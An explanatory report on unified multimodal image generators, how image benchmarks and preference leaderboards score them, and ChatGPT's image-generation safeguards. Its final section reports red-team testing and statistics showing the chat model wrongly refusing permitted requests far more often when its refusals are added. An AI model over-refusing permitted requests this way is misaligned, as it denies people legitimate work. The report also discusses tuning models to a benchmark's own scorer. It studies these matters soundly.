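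Information passes between image patches in both directions, so the patch with the first candle can adjust to the patch with the third. The words of the request still cannot use information from the picture that follows them. In a model with 760 million parameters, this change cut the Fréchet distance from 61.3 to 20.3. It made almost no difference (16.8 to 16.7) in a version with U-Net layers around the transformer, because those layers already pass information between patches in both directions.

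When Transfusion receives the request for a cake, it continues the text as any language model would. If it generates the marker that opens a picture, it switches to diffusion. It appends patches of noise, runs 250 denoising steps, adds a closing marker and returns to generating text.

Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with Chameleon's method in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the same data. Transfusion needed about 3% of Chameleon's computation to match its Fréchet distance, and 22% to match its captions. It was also better at plain text, which surprised them because both methods handle text in the same way. On a set of text-only tests, a small language model scored 53.7%. Adding images by diffusion lowered the score to 51.7%, while adding them by Chameleon's method lowered it to 48.9%. Chameleon's drop came partly from architectural changes it needs for stable training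 and partly from the image tokens. Text and image tokens may compete for probability in the output, or diffusion may use less of the network's capacity.

Transfusion's training weakens its ability to interpret pictures. When a picture comes before its caption in training, the picture contains diffusion noise, so the model partly learns to describe noisy pictures. Limiting the noise in these cases improved its captions.

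BAGEL, from the Chinese company ByteDance, keeps the two losses but separates most of the weights. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two complete sets of transformer weights. One set processes text and the pictures the model reads, and the other processes the latents of the picture it draws. The two sets exchange information through shared attention in every layer. According to *G²TR* (2026), the model has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active at a time. In a test with smaller models, full separation gave lower losses than sharing all the weights or duplicating only some of them, with the same amount of computation. The advantage was largest for drawing, which suggests that the two tasks push the weights toward different values during training.

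BAGEL also avoids the problem of noisy pictures. It learns to draw from a noisy copy of each picture, while later text and pictures use a clean copy and features from a separate reading encoder. It scores 85.0 on MMBench, slightly above the 83.5 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model built only for reading. On a test of real editing requests, it scored 6.52, close to the specialist Step1X-Edit at 6.70 but behind GPT-4o at 7.53. BAGEL reached 85% of its best drawing score after 0.68 trillion training tokens, but reaching 85% of its best editing score took 2.64 trillion for ordinary edits and 3.61 trillion for edits that require reasoning.

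Two smaller models take related approaches. JanusFlow, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter relative of Janus, generates images with rectified flow inside the language model. Show-o also uses a single transformer, but it represents images as tokens from a codebook and fills in many at a time in a random-looking order. This is a form of diffusion that works on tokens instead of decimal numbers.

### A language model that directs a separate generator

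OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image generate images with a diffusion transformer that is separate from the language model. The language model passes it hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each word before producing its output.

*OmniGen2* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a pretrained vision-language model, and keeps it frozen for most of the training. One special token is added to the model's vocabulary. When the model outputs that token in response to the request for a cake, the program passes the last layer's hidden states for the text to a diffusion transformer, which generates the picture from noise. For an edit, the diffusion transformer also receives latents of the uploaded picture, so it can preserve details the hidden states leave out.

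This design preserves language ability almost automatically. OmniGen2 scores 79.1 on MMBench, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone. Training also takes less compute because it mostly involves the generator. Deng and colleagues object that such designs usually compress everything the language model has computed into a small, fixed number of tokens, which could lose information in a long conversation. OmniGen2 instead passes one hidden state for each text token. Still, information flows only once, from the end of one network to the start of the other, whereas BAGEL's two halves exchange information in every layer.

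Alibaba's Qwen-Image also uses the last hidden states of a language model as its description of the picture. InternVL-U, a 4-billion-parameter model that *G²TR* describes, likewise adds a diffusion generator to a model that could already read pictures.

OmniGen2 has the highest reported score of these models, 0.95, on GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. That score is poor evidence for the architecture because it came after reinforcement learning that used GenEval's own scoring as the reward. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.80 for OmniGen2, evidently without that training. On OneIG-Bench, a broader test that was not part of the reward, OmniGen2 ranks behind Qwen-Image.

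### Diffusion for both text and pictures

MMaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, departs from the usual approach by using diffusion for text as well as images. It works on tokens, with blanks instead of noise. To draw the cake, it starts with a row of blank image tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and predicts the rest again. If it kept 20 tokens per round, a picture of 576 tokens would take 29 rounds. It answers questions the same way, filling in blank words in any order.

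Because every position can draw on every other, the design suits edits that replace one part of a picture and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers disagree about its speed. *CHEERS* (2026), which introduces a newer hybrid model, calls models of this design significantly faster than autoregressive ones, but *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists slow generation as a drawback. Both can be right, since the model needs fewer rounds but has to process the whole sequence in each.

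Wang and colleagues also consider these models weaker at step-by-step reasoning, and *Argus-Unified* attributes their modest results partly to the difficulty of capturing word order. On MME, a test of visual perception, MMaDA scores 1,411, higher than Emu3 (1,244) but lower than Janus-Pro-7B (1,567) and BAGEL (1,687).

Where a model has GenEval scores both with and without expanded prompts, the table gives the score without them. The scores come from the comparisons in Deng and colleagues, *CHEERS*, *Argus-Unified*, and Pan and colleagues.

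| Model | Parameters | How it draws | GenEval | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 7 billion | Image tokens in order; separate encoder for reading | 0.80 | 79.2 |
| Chameleon | 7 billion | Image tokens in order | 0.39 | 35.7 |
| Emu3 | 8 billion | Image tokens in order | 0.54 | 58.5 |
| Transfusion | 7.3 billion | Diffusion inside the language model | 0.63 | – |
| JanusFlow | 1.3 billion | Rectified flow inside the language model | 0.63 | 74.9 |
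| BAGEL | 14 billion, half active | Rectified flow with its own weights | 0.82 | 85.0 |
| Show-o | 1.3 billion | Many image tokens per round | 0.53 | – |
| OmniGen2 | 3 billion plus generator | Separate diffusion transformer | 0.80 | 79.1 |
| MMaDA | 8 billion | Many image tokens per round; text too | 0.63 | – |

These scores can't be used to rank the designs, because the models also differ in size and training data. Better data can raise the score considerably. Janus and Janus-Pro-1B are about the same size and both use image tokens, but Janus scores 0.61 and Janus-Pro-1B, which was trained on better data, scores 0.73. JanusFlow, which is also about that size but uses rectified flow, scores 0.63. A later version of Show-o that generates 512 × 512 pixel images scores 0.68.

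### Whether understanding improves drawing

One of the main arguments for unified models is that a model should draw better if it understands what it draws. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, with requests much like the one for the cake. They wrote 300 prompts that give the number of objects as a calculation, such as "3 − 2" erasers. The answers were all below seven, so that models would not fail merely because they cannot draw many objects. Another 600 prompts used made-up rules. For example, if the letter A stands for 1, and 1 stands for a cat, the model should draw a cat when asked for the animal that A represents. These prompts came in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and a model had to get both right. An AI model described each picture and compared the description with the correct answer.

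| Model | Calculations, easiest to hardest | Made-up rules, easiest to hardest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 4%, 3%, 3% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 13%, 7%, 10% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 5.0% |
| BAGEL | 7%, 6%, 4% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 2.8% |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 60%, 44%, 23% | 75%, 57%, 46% | 50.8% |

Without written reasoning, the models did worse than chance. A model that drew one to six objects at random would get the number right about 17% of the time, and one that guessed between the two possible objects would get a quarter of the pairs right. Niu and colleagues conclude that the models match words to images without working out what the request means. The numbers in the prompt may even have led the models to draw the wrong number of objects.

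The large improvement with written reasoning shows that BAGEL's language half can solve these problems, but not that putting both halves in one model helps. Once BAGEL has written that the answer is three, it only needs to follow an ordinary prompt for three candles. A separate language model could have written that prompt, just as ChatGPT wrote prompts for DALL-E 3. The results are similar on WISE, a test of prompts that require general knowledge. BAGEL scores 0.52 without written reasoning, about the same as FLUX.1-dev (0.50), which only generates images, and 0.70 with it.

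In a second experiment, Niu and colleagues trained the language part of each model on facts about invented people, such as Kaelorix, who likes strawberries, and then asked for a picture of the person or their favourite fruit. BAGEL succeeded in 6% of cases and Janus-Pro in 4%, even though Janus-Pro uses the same transformer for reading and drawing. BLIP3-o, which passes information to a separate generator through a set of learned queries, did best at 16%. Written reasoning raised BAGEL's score to 44%, but mostly when the prompt gave the person's name. When the prompt described the person instead, BAGEL reached only 15%. So closer integration did not help models use learned facts when generating images, at least among the few models tested.

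Training can teach a model to do some of the reasoning without writing it out. Niu and colleagues had BAGEL solve problems in writing, kept the pictures that its own reading half judged correct, and trained it to produce them directly from the prompts. Training on the easiest calculations raised its score without written reasoning from 7% to 29% on those calculations and from 4% to 16% on the hardest. For the made-up rules, training on hard examples failed because the model learned to draw the same object every time, which is right half the time. Starting with easy examples and then using harder ones worked better, with final scores of 64%, 46% and 27%.

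Pan and colleagues used a model's reading ability as a teacher in another way. Their method has the model draw a picture, then measures how probable its reading half finds the original prompt as a description of that picture:

P = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_L)^(1/L)

where p_j is the probability of the j-th token of the prompt, given the picture and the tokens before it. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the result is 0.216^(1/3) = 0.6. A picture with two candles instead of three would make the word "three" less probable and lower the score. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the GenEval score of X-Omni, a hybrid model, from 0.68 to 0.81. Understanding improved drawing here, but again a separate model could have done the judging.

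The best evidence that training a model to understand images helps it generate them comes from *Argus-Unified*, a small autoregressive model from Sony. Its developers trained the same architecture twice on the same data. One version started from a language model and an image encoder that had never been trained together, and scored 0.61 on GenEval. The other started from a model that combined those parts and had already been trained to understand images, and it scored 0.71. Some of the gain may come from the additional training itself, although that training covered image understanding, not generation. Starting from the already trained model also saved money, since the whole model cost about $2,000 to train.

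*CHEERS* tested the reverse, whether learning to draw harms reading. Adding drawing examples to the training had little effect, changing the model's scores on five reading tests by between −1.0 and +1.9 points. Unlike Janus, this model uses one encoder for both tasks. It sends the general content of a picture through the language model and adds fine detail separately throughout drawing, most strongly in the final steps. Its results weaken the case that a good unified model needs two encoders. *CHEERS* also credits the model's good drawing to knowledge shared between the tasks, but it did not test a version trained only to draw, which would be needed to check this.

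### Where a refusal could arise

Suppose a user asks for a realistic photograph of a politician's arrest that never happened. In all these designs, some part of the model processes the words and could, with suitable training, recognise that the picture would be deceptive, but that part may not be able to stop the model from drawing it. BAGEL could do arithmetic in writing and still draw the wrong number of objects. Similarly, a model that can explain in writing why a picture would be deceptive may still draw it when asked directly.

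Chameleon and Emu3 could refuse requests most naturally because each uses a single network to choose every token from one vocabulary. Either model can begin a written refusal instead of a picture if the program allows text at that point. Emu3's training makes this less likely. Its developers trained it separately for drawing and for answering questions, and only image tokens counted toward the training loss in the drawing stage. That stage also included training on people's preferences between pictures. The aim was better-looking pictures that matched their prompts, but developers could use the same method to teach the model to avoid harmful ones.

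Transfusion switches from text to a picture at a single point, when it writes the marker that opens a picture instead of continuing with text. The program then runs all the denoising steps, and no output of the model can halt them. BAGEL can write out its reasoning before it draws. The model could refuse at that stage, and a text filter could check the reasoning as well as the request. An application that skips the reasoning to save time loses both opportunities.

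In OmniGen2, the generator starts only after the language model writes the special token, so the language model can block an image by not writing it. Since the language model stayed frozen for most of the training, it may also have kept some of the refusals it learned as a chatbot. Qwen-Image uses a similar pair of networks but passes the language model's hidden states straight to the generator, without first generating a text response. The language model therefore can't refuse a request, even one it would refuse in conversation, and the generator has no way to stop if the hidden states contain signs of a refusal.

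MMaDA has no natural point at which to choose between text and a picture either, because the program sets which blanks are for each before the first round. Developers could have the model fill in a short text answer first and start the picture only if that answer is not a refusal. The same extra step would work for Qwen-Image, though it would slightly delay each picture.

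## How image generators are scored, and what Janus-Pro's lead over DALL-E 3 shows

When DeepSeek released Janus-Pro-7B in January 2025, it published results from two tests of how well a picture matches its prompt. Janus-Pro scored higher than DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on both.

| Test | Janus-Pro-7B | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | DALL-E 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
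| DPG-Bench (0 to 100) | 84.19 | 84.08 | 83.50 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that their approach has "better instruction-following capabilities". Yet people who compare the pictures rank Janus-Pro well below DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. Both results can be right, because the two tests Chen and colleagues used ignore most of what people see in a picture.

### How GenEval works

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) designed *GenEval* to work without human judges. They filled six templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions to make 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of three clocks". The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. The six tasks are to draw one object, two different objects, two to four objects of one kind, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects that each have their own colour.

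An object detector trained on COCO then draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a confidence score. The program normally accepts detections with a score above 0.3, but for counting it requires 0.9, because the detector tends to find too many objects when several of the same kind appear together. To check a position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes, which must be a minimum distance apart. To check a colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose the best match from a list of colours.

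A picture is correct only if it matches everything in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a red dog and a blue chair and the picture has a blue dog and a red chair, it scores zero. Each task's score is the share of correct pictures, and the overall score is the average of the six task scores.

Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with people's judgments of 1,200 images. The program's verdicts matched a human judge's 83% of the time, and two human judges agreed 88% of the time, so in 2023 the program was nearly as reliable as a person.

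### How DPG-Bench works

In *ELLA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced DPG-Bench to test image generators on longer prompts. Its 1,065 prompts average 67 words, compared with 9 to 17 in the earlier tests they examined. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, mostly by adding detail to short ones, and people checked them.

GPT-4 also broke each prompt down into questions. For a raccoon in a black suit, these might be "Is there a raccoon?", "Is it wearing a suit?" and "Is the suit black?" The questions are linked in a graph, so if there is no raccoon, the questions about its suit also count as failed. The generator draws four pictures for each prompt, and mPLUG-large, a model that can read images, answers the questions. A prompt's score is the average over its questions, and the final score is the average over all prompts. Unlike GenEval, DPG-Bench gives partial credit, so a picture with nine of ten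 details right can score 90 rather than 0.

The differences between the three systems on this test are too small to mean much. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 1,065 prompts has a standard error of 20/√1065, or about 0.6 points. Janus-Pro leads Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by 0.11 points and DALL-E 3 by 0.69. Using the same prompts for every model makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but hardly enough to make a lead of 0.11 meaningful.

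The scores by question type also show no clear winner. DALL-E 3 beats Janus-Pro on four of the five types: the overall scene, the objects, the relations between them and a mixed "other" group. Janus-Pro leads only on attributes such as colour, by 89.40 to 88.39. Janus-Pro can still have the higher final score because some types are more common than others, and because the final score also counts questions that fail when an earlier one does.

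### Where Janus-Pro's lead on GenEval comes from

GenEval shows a larger difference, and Chen and colleagues published the scores for all six tasks.

| Task | Janus-Pro-7B | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | DALL-E 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One object | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Two objects | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Counting | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Colour | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Position | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
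| Two objects, two colours | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Average without position | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Janus-Pro's six scores add up to 0.35 more than those of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The whole lead comes from the position task, where Janus-Pro scores 0.46 higher. Stable Diffusion is 0.11 ahead on the other five tasks combined, mainly because it counts better.

Janus-Pro's lead over DALL-E 3 is broader. The differences across all the tasks add up to 0.81, of which 0.36, or 44%, comes from position, 0.21 from giving two objects the right colours and 0.12 from counting. Without the position task, Janus-Pro would still be ahead, with an average score of 0.81 to DALL-E 3's 0.72. OpenAI had already traced DALL-E 3's weakness on position to a captioner that was unreliable about where objects were.

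It is less clear why Janus-Pro does so well on position. Generating images one token at a time does not fully explain it, because other autoregressive models score very low. Emu3 scored 0.17, and LlamaGen, whose codebook Janus-Pro uses, scored 0.07. The original Janus scored 0.46. Janus-Pro-1B, which is about the same size but had better data and a revised training procedure, scored 0.65, and the 7B model reached 0.79. So data, training and size all seem to have helped. The scoring rule may also have helped, because it favours objects that stand clearly apart. A model that draws them overlapping, as they often do in real photographs, can lose points for a correct picture.

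The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that Janus-Pro is better than DALL-E 3 at following short instructions about a few everyday objects, especially about where to place them. Neither GenEval nor DPG-Bench scores resolution, realism, legible lettering, image editing or safety. A blurry dog to the left of a misshapen chair passes GenEval if the detector recognises both. This helps Janus-Pro, which generates images of only 384 × 384 pixels.

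### Votes and ratings

Preference leaderboards measure what the automatic tests leave out. A visitor sees two pictures made from the same prompt, without the names of the models, and picks the better one. The leaderboard turns many such votes into a rating for each model, usually with the Elo system, which chess players also use. In this system, the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

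P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, run by a company that tests AI models, gave DALL-E 3 a rating of 776 and Janus-Pro 532 in its autumn 2026 ranking. The difference is 244 points, so the probability that a voter prefers DALL-E 3's picture is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−244/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.245) = 0.80

In the simplest version of the system, the ratings change after every vote:

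R_new = R_old + K · (S − P)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the probability of winning that the old ratings implied, and K sets the size of the change. With K = 32, Janus-Pro would gain about 26 points for an unexpected win over DALL-E 3 and lose about 6 for an expected defeat. Ratings stop drifting once models win about as often as their ratings predict.

A model's rating is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings on the same leaderboard at the same time. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis rated OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at 1339 and GPT Image 1.5 at 1265. A few months later, the ratings were 1171 and 1105. Both had dropped by more than 150 points, but the gap between them had only narrowed from 74 points to 66. For the same reason, a rating on one leaderboard can't be compared with a rating on another.

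A study with expert judges gave a result similar to that from anonymous visitors, who may vote carelessly. In *AI Image Generation Evaluation Results Released*, a study from the University of Hong Kong, Jiang, Wu and colleagues had people with an art background compare pictures from 22 systems. Many of the prompts came from ordinary users. One example was a request for a crayon drawing of a goat in glasses teaching a class of small animals. The experts judged how well the picture followed the prompt, whether it was free of factual errors, and how good it looked. DALL-E 3 came ninth with a rating of 1025, Stable Diffusion 3 Large 15th with 995, and Janus-Pro last with 810. By the formula above, the experts would prefer DALL-E 3 to Janus-Pro 78% of the time, almost the same as the public.

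Preference votes have the opposite weakness to GenEval. They combine every quality of an image into one choice, so they can't show whether Janus-Pro loses because of its low resolution, its misshapen details or how it follows the prompt. A voter may also choose the prettier picture without noticing that it has four clocks when the prompt asked for three.

### How GenEval went out of date

GenEval's results were close to human judgments in 2023 but have become less accurate as image generators have improved. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures by eight models and compared them with the detector's results.

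| Model | Score from the detector | Score from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The detector scored the oldest model slightly too high and Google's Nano Banana 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The 17.7-point error is much larger than the gains of two or three points that new papers often present as progress. The detector was trained on photographs in which a dining table usually appears from above, surrounded by chairs or people. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew tables like that. BAGEL drew a table that a person would accept, but the detector labelled it a bench.

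Other researchers have found similar errors. According to *Echo-4o* (2025), the detector often rejects correct pictures of a green hotdog because it does not associate hotdogs with that colour. In *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to make generators follow prompts better, GPT-5.5 checked 227 of the paper's own pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct.

These errors weaken the case for Janus-Pro. Its score of 0.80 is higher than the 0.75 that the detector gave Nano Banana, but based on Artificial Analysis' ratings, voters would prefer Nano Banana to Janus-Pro 93% of the time. Kamath and colleagues did not audit Janus-Pro or DALL-E 3, so the detector's error for those two is unknown. They found that longer, rewritten prompts raised the detector's score for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 0.79, which removes nearly all of Janus-Pro's lead over it.

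GenEval has also become too easy. With rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7% of Nano Banana's pictures correct, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. *RAISE* (2026) reached 0.94 on the detector's scoring without further training the generator, by checking each picture against the prompt and repeatedly revising it.

A third problem is that developers can train for the test. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) trained a model on prompts in GenEval's format, after making sure none matched the 553 test prompts. That rules out memorising the test, but a model can still learn its templates. The paper also reports results on GenEval 2, partly to reduce this effect.

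### Harder tests

Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to replace the original GenEval. It has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements. An element is an object, a number, an attribute or a relation. Half of the benchmark's 40 objects come from outside COCO. A typical prompt asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. A model that reads images estimates the probability that each element is correct, and the picture's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Pan and colleagues used the same formula for their reward.

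If three elements have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.55. One bad mistake therefore lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average, which is appropriate when the image has to match the whole prompt.

Human judges found that Nano Banana got 84.4% of the individual elements right but only 31.0% of the complete prompts. The lower figure is close to what we would expect if errors were independent, since a model that gets each element right 84.4% of the time would then get all seven elements of a prompt right about 30% of the time (0.844^7). Stable Diffusion 3 Medium got 14.0% of complete prompts right, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 14.3% and Qwen-Image 26.8%.

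*Echo-4o* introduced another replacement, GenEval++, which uses a more complicated set of 280 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. Kamath and colleagues advise against closed judges, because a company can change or withdraw them, and then nobody can repeat the test. They also found that judges tend to be less reliable on pictures from generators released after them. Asking about one element at a time reduced this problem but may not prevent it permanently. *DynEval* (2026) addresses a different gap in the original GenEval by scoring image quality as well as the match with the prompt.

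*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the most difficult test of this group. Its 801 prompts include a compass whose needle points towards the setting sun and 23 dice that add up to 131. To check the dice, a model that reads images draws a box around each die and records its number, and an ordinary program does the counting and adding. On 117 difficult questions, the judging model's answers matched people's 68.4% of the time when it was asked directly and 91.5% when it marked up the picture first.

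| System | Prompts with every difficult requirement met |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.3% |

GPT-6 Astra is a language model that made its pictures by writing web pages to display them. It was the most accurate because these prompts mostly require reasoning, but its pictures were rated less beautiful than GPT-Image-2.5's. Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score. A language model can work out which 23 numbers add up to 131, so that the generator only has to draw the picture. BAGEL similarly did better when it first reasoned in writing.

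Scores on GenOlympiad, which measures accuracy, correlate strongly with ratings on preference leaderboards. Nano Banana Pro is an exception, because it beat every other image generator on the test but ranked only in the middle on the three leaderboards the researchers checked.

### The ranking in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' ranking of 165 models, with entries as recent as September 2026, shows how much the field has advanced. The last column gives each model's expected win rate against the leader, calculated from their rating difference with the Elo formula.

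| Model | Released | Rank | Rating | Chance that a voter prefers the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 1 | 1195 | – |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (SpaceX's AI division) | August 2026 | 4 | 1153 | 56% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 (Microsoft) | August 2026 | 5 | 1148 | 57% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | February 2026 | 6 | 1124 | 60% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba) | September 2026 | 18 | 1035 | 72% |
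| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 130 | 839 | 89% |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 146 | 776 | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | 155 | 720 | 94% |
| Janus-Pro | January 2025 | 164 | 532 | 98% |

OpenAI also holds second and third place. Rankings differ somewhat on other leaderboards. On Arena, another site where visitors vote, MAI-Image-2.6 entered in second place, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the same list in 11th place at the end of November, the highest of any Chinese model. On a third site, Design Arena, EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT Image 2.x models were still ahead of the best Chinese model, SenseNova U1 Pro, which came sixth.

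Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Janus-Pro are all obsolete as image generators. Janus-Pro was already far behind on picture quality when it came out, and the only model below it on Artificial Analysis' list is Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022. DALL-E 3 was a leading model in 2023 and now loses to the best about eleven times out of twelve. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has held up best of the three, but people who want open weights can now choose Qwen-Image-2.1, the highest-placed open model, which voters would prefer about 76% of the time. The 17 models above Qwen-Image-2.1 are all closed, so the companies that run them can still check every request.

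## ChatGPT's built-in image generation: safeguards around a closed model

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. It published separate safety reports, which it calls system cards, for two later versions, ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and 2.5 (September 2026). OpenAI has not published the weights of any of these generators, so most of what outsiders know about their safeguards comes from the company's documents.

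### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

In its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model on "the joint distribution of online images and text", meaning that the model learned how pictures relate to words and to each other. The model takes the whole conversation into account, including uploaded pictures, so a user can ask for a cartoon character and later change its hat without describing the character again. According to the post, it can handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggle with five to eight.

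In the addendum to GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI added that the generator is autoregressive, unlike DALL-E 3. Neither document gives the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the number of tokens per image, and neither describes how the model's output becomes pixels. GPT-4o might decode image tokens directly, as Janus-Pro does, or pass them to a diffusion model that generates the final image.

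The addendum describes the safeguards in more detail. Although the generator is part of GPT-4o, the chat model has to call an image tool before generation starts. OpenAI can check the request at that point, much as it could when ChatGPT wrote prompts for DALL-E 3.

OpenAI names three abilities that create new risks. GPT-4o can transform uploaded photographs, so someone could alter a picture of a real person to humiliate them. It can also make pictures that look like photographs, which makes an invented event more believable, though DALL-E 3 could already do this to a lesser extent. Finally, GPT-4o follows detailed instructions and writes legible text, so without safeguards it could draw a labelled diagram for making a weapon. A filter that detects nudity or blood would miss such a diagram because the harm comes from the information it contains.

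The chat model can refuse to call the image tool. If it calls the tool, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded pictures. A classifier for child abuse material and a reasoning model then check the generated picture before the user sees it. OpenAI trained the reasoning model to apply the company's written policies, so in principle it can consider context, unlike Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which compares a picture with a fixed list of concepts. Users who appear to be under 18 get stricter limits.

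### Rules for real people and children

DALL-E 3's safeguards were meant to prevent all pictures of public figures. With GPT-4o, OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures, citing their value for education, history, satire and political speech. It still blocks some pictures of them, including erotic and hateful ones. Public figures can also opt out of appearing, though this protects only those who know about the option and use it.

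The rules for GPT-4o do not clearly cover a realistic picture of a politician's arrest that never happened, since such a picture need not be violent, hateful or erotic. OpenAI was clearer in the later system cards, where it wrote that political and other sensitive deepfakes of real people and events violate its policies.

The rules for children were stricter. GPT-4o could draw a realistic child from a text prompt, but at launch OpenAI did not allow it to edit uploaded photographs of children or draw realistic pictures of public figures who are minors. To enforce the rule on uploads, OpenAI built a classifier that labels each one as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. A photograph of both an adult and a child is classified as showing a child.

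OpenAI tested this classifier on nearly 4,000 images and reported its recall and precision:

recall = children recognised / all pictures of children

precision = children recognised / all pictures labelled "child"

The classifier recognised about 1,080 of the 1,113 pictures of children (97% recall) and missed about 33. It labelled about 1,350 pictures "child" and was wrong about 270 of them (80% precision). Many of the 270 were probably young-looking adults, since the classifier also failed to recognise about 206 of the 919 adults. OpenAI deliberately tuned it to err towards "child". Wrongly stopping an adult from editing a photograph does much less harm than letting someone alter a photograph of a child.

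OpenAI also uses a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn to compare every upload with a database of known abuse images. If OpenAI confirms a match, it rejects the picture, bans the account and reports the case to the US clearing house for such material. A second Thorn tool checks both uploads and the pictures GPT-4o generates for abuse images not yet in the database.

The later system cards contain few rules this specific. In both, OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but does not say whether public figures can still opt out or whether the ban on editing photographs of children still applies.

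### What the chat model's refusals cost

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safeguards with and without refusals by the chat model. Outside testers, some of them from the data company Scale AI, tried to obtain forbidden pictures, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. With only the filters on prompts and pictures, 4.5% of results were unsafe and 5.9% were wrongful refusals. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%.

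Per 1,000 requests, the extra safeguard reduced unsafe results from 45 to 29 but increased wrongful refusals from 59 to 144. This is about five additional wrongful refusals for each unsafe result prevented.

OpenAI ran the same comparison on AI-written conversations and on prompts meant to reflect real use. The table gives failures per 1,000 requests, with the human testers' results split into two of their categories.

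| Test | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human testers, all | 45 | 29 | 59 | 144 |
| – erotic content | 29 | 21 | 88 | 116 |
| – violence, abuse and hate | 86 | 48 | 83 | 205 |
| AI-written conversations | 31 | 25 | 101 | 170 |
| Real-world scenarios | 71 | 68 | 4 | 7 |

The chat model made the biggest difference on violence, abuse and hate, where it prevented almost half of the unsafe results but raised wrongful refusals to a fifth. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful graphic violence is hard to separate from violence in art, education or documentaries. The chat model also has to decide based on what a request might produce, whereas an output filter can check the image itself.

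On the real-world scenarios, the chat model hardly changed either rate. Surprisingly, the unsafe rate was higher on these scenarios than on conversations designed to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI does not explain why, but the safeguards wrongly refused very few of the real-world requests, so they may have intervened less often.

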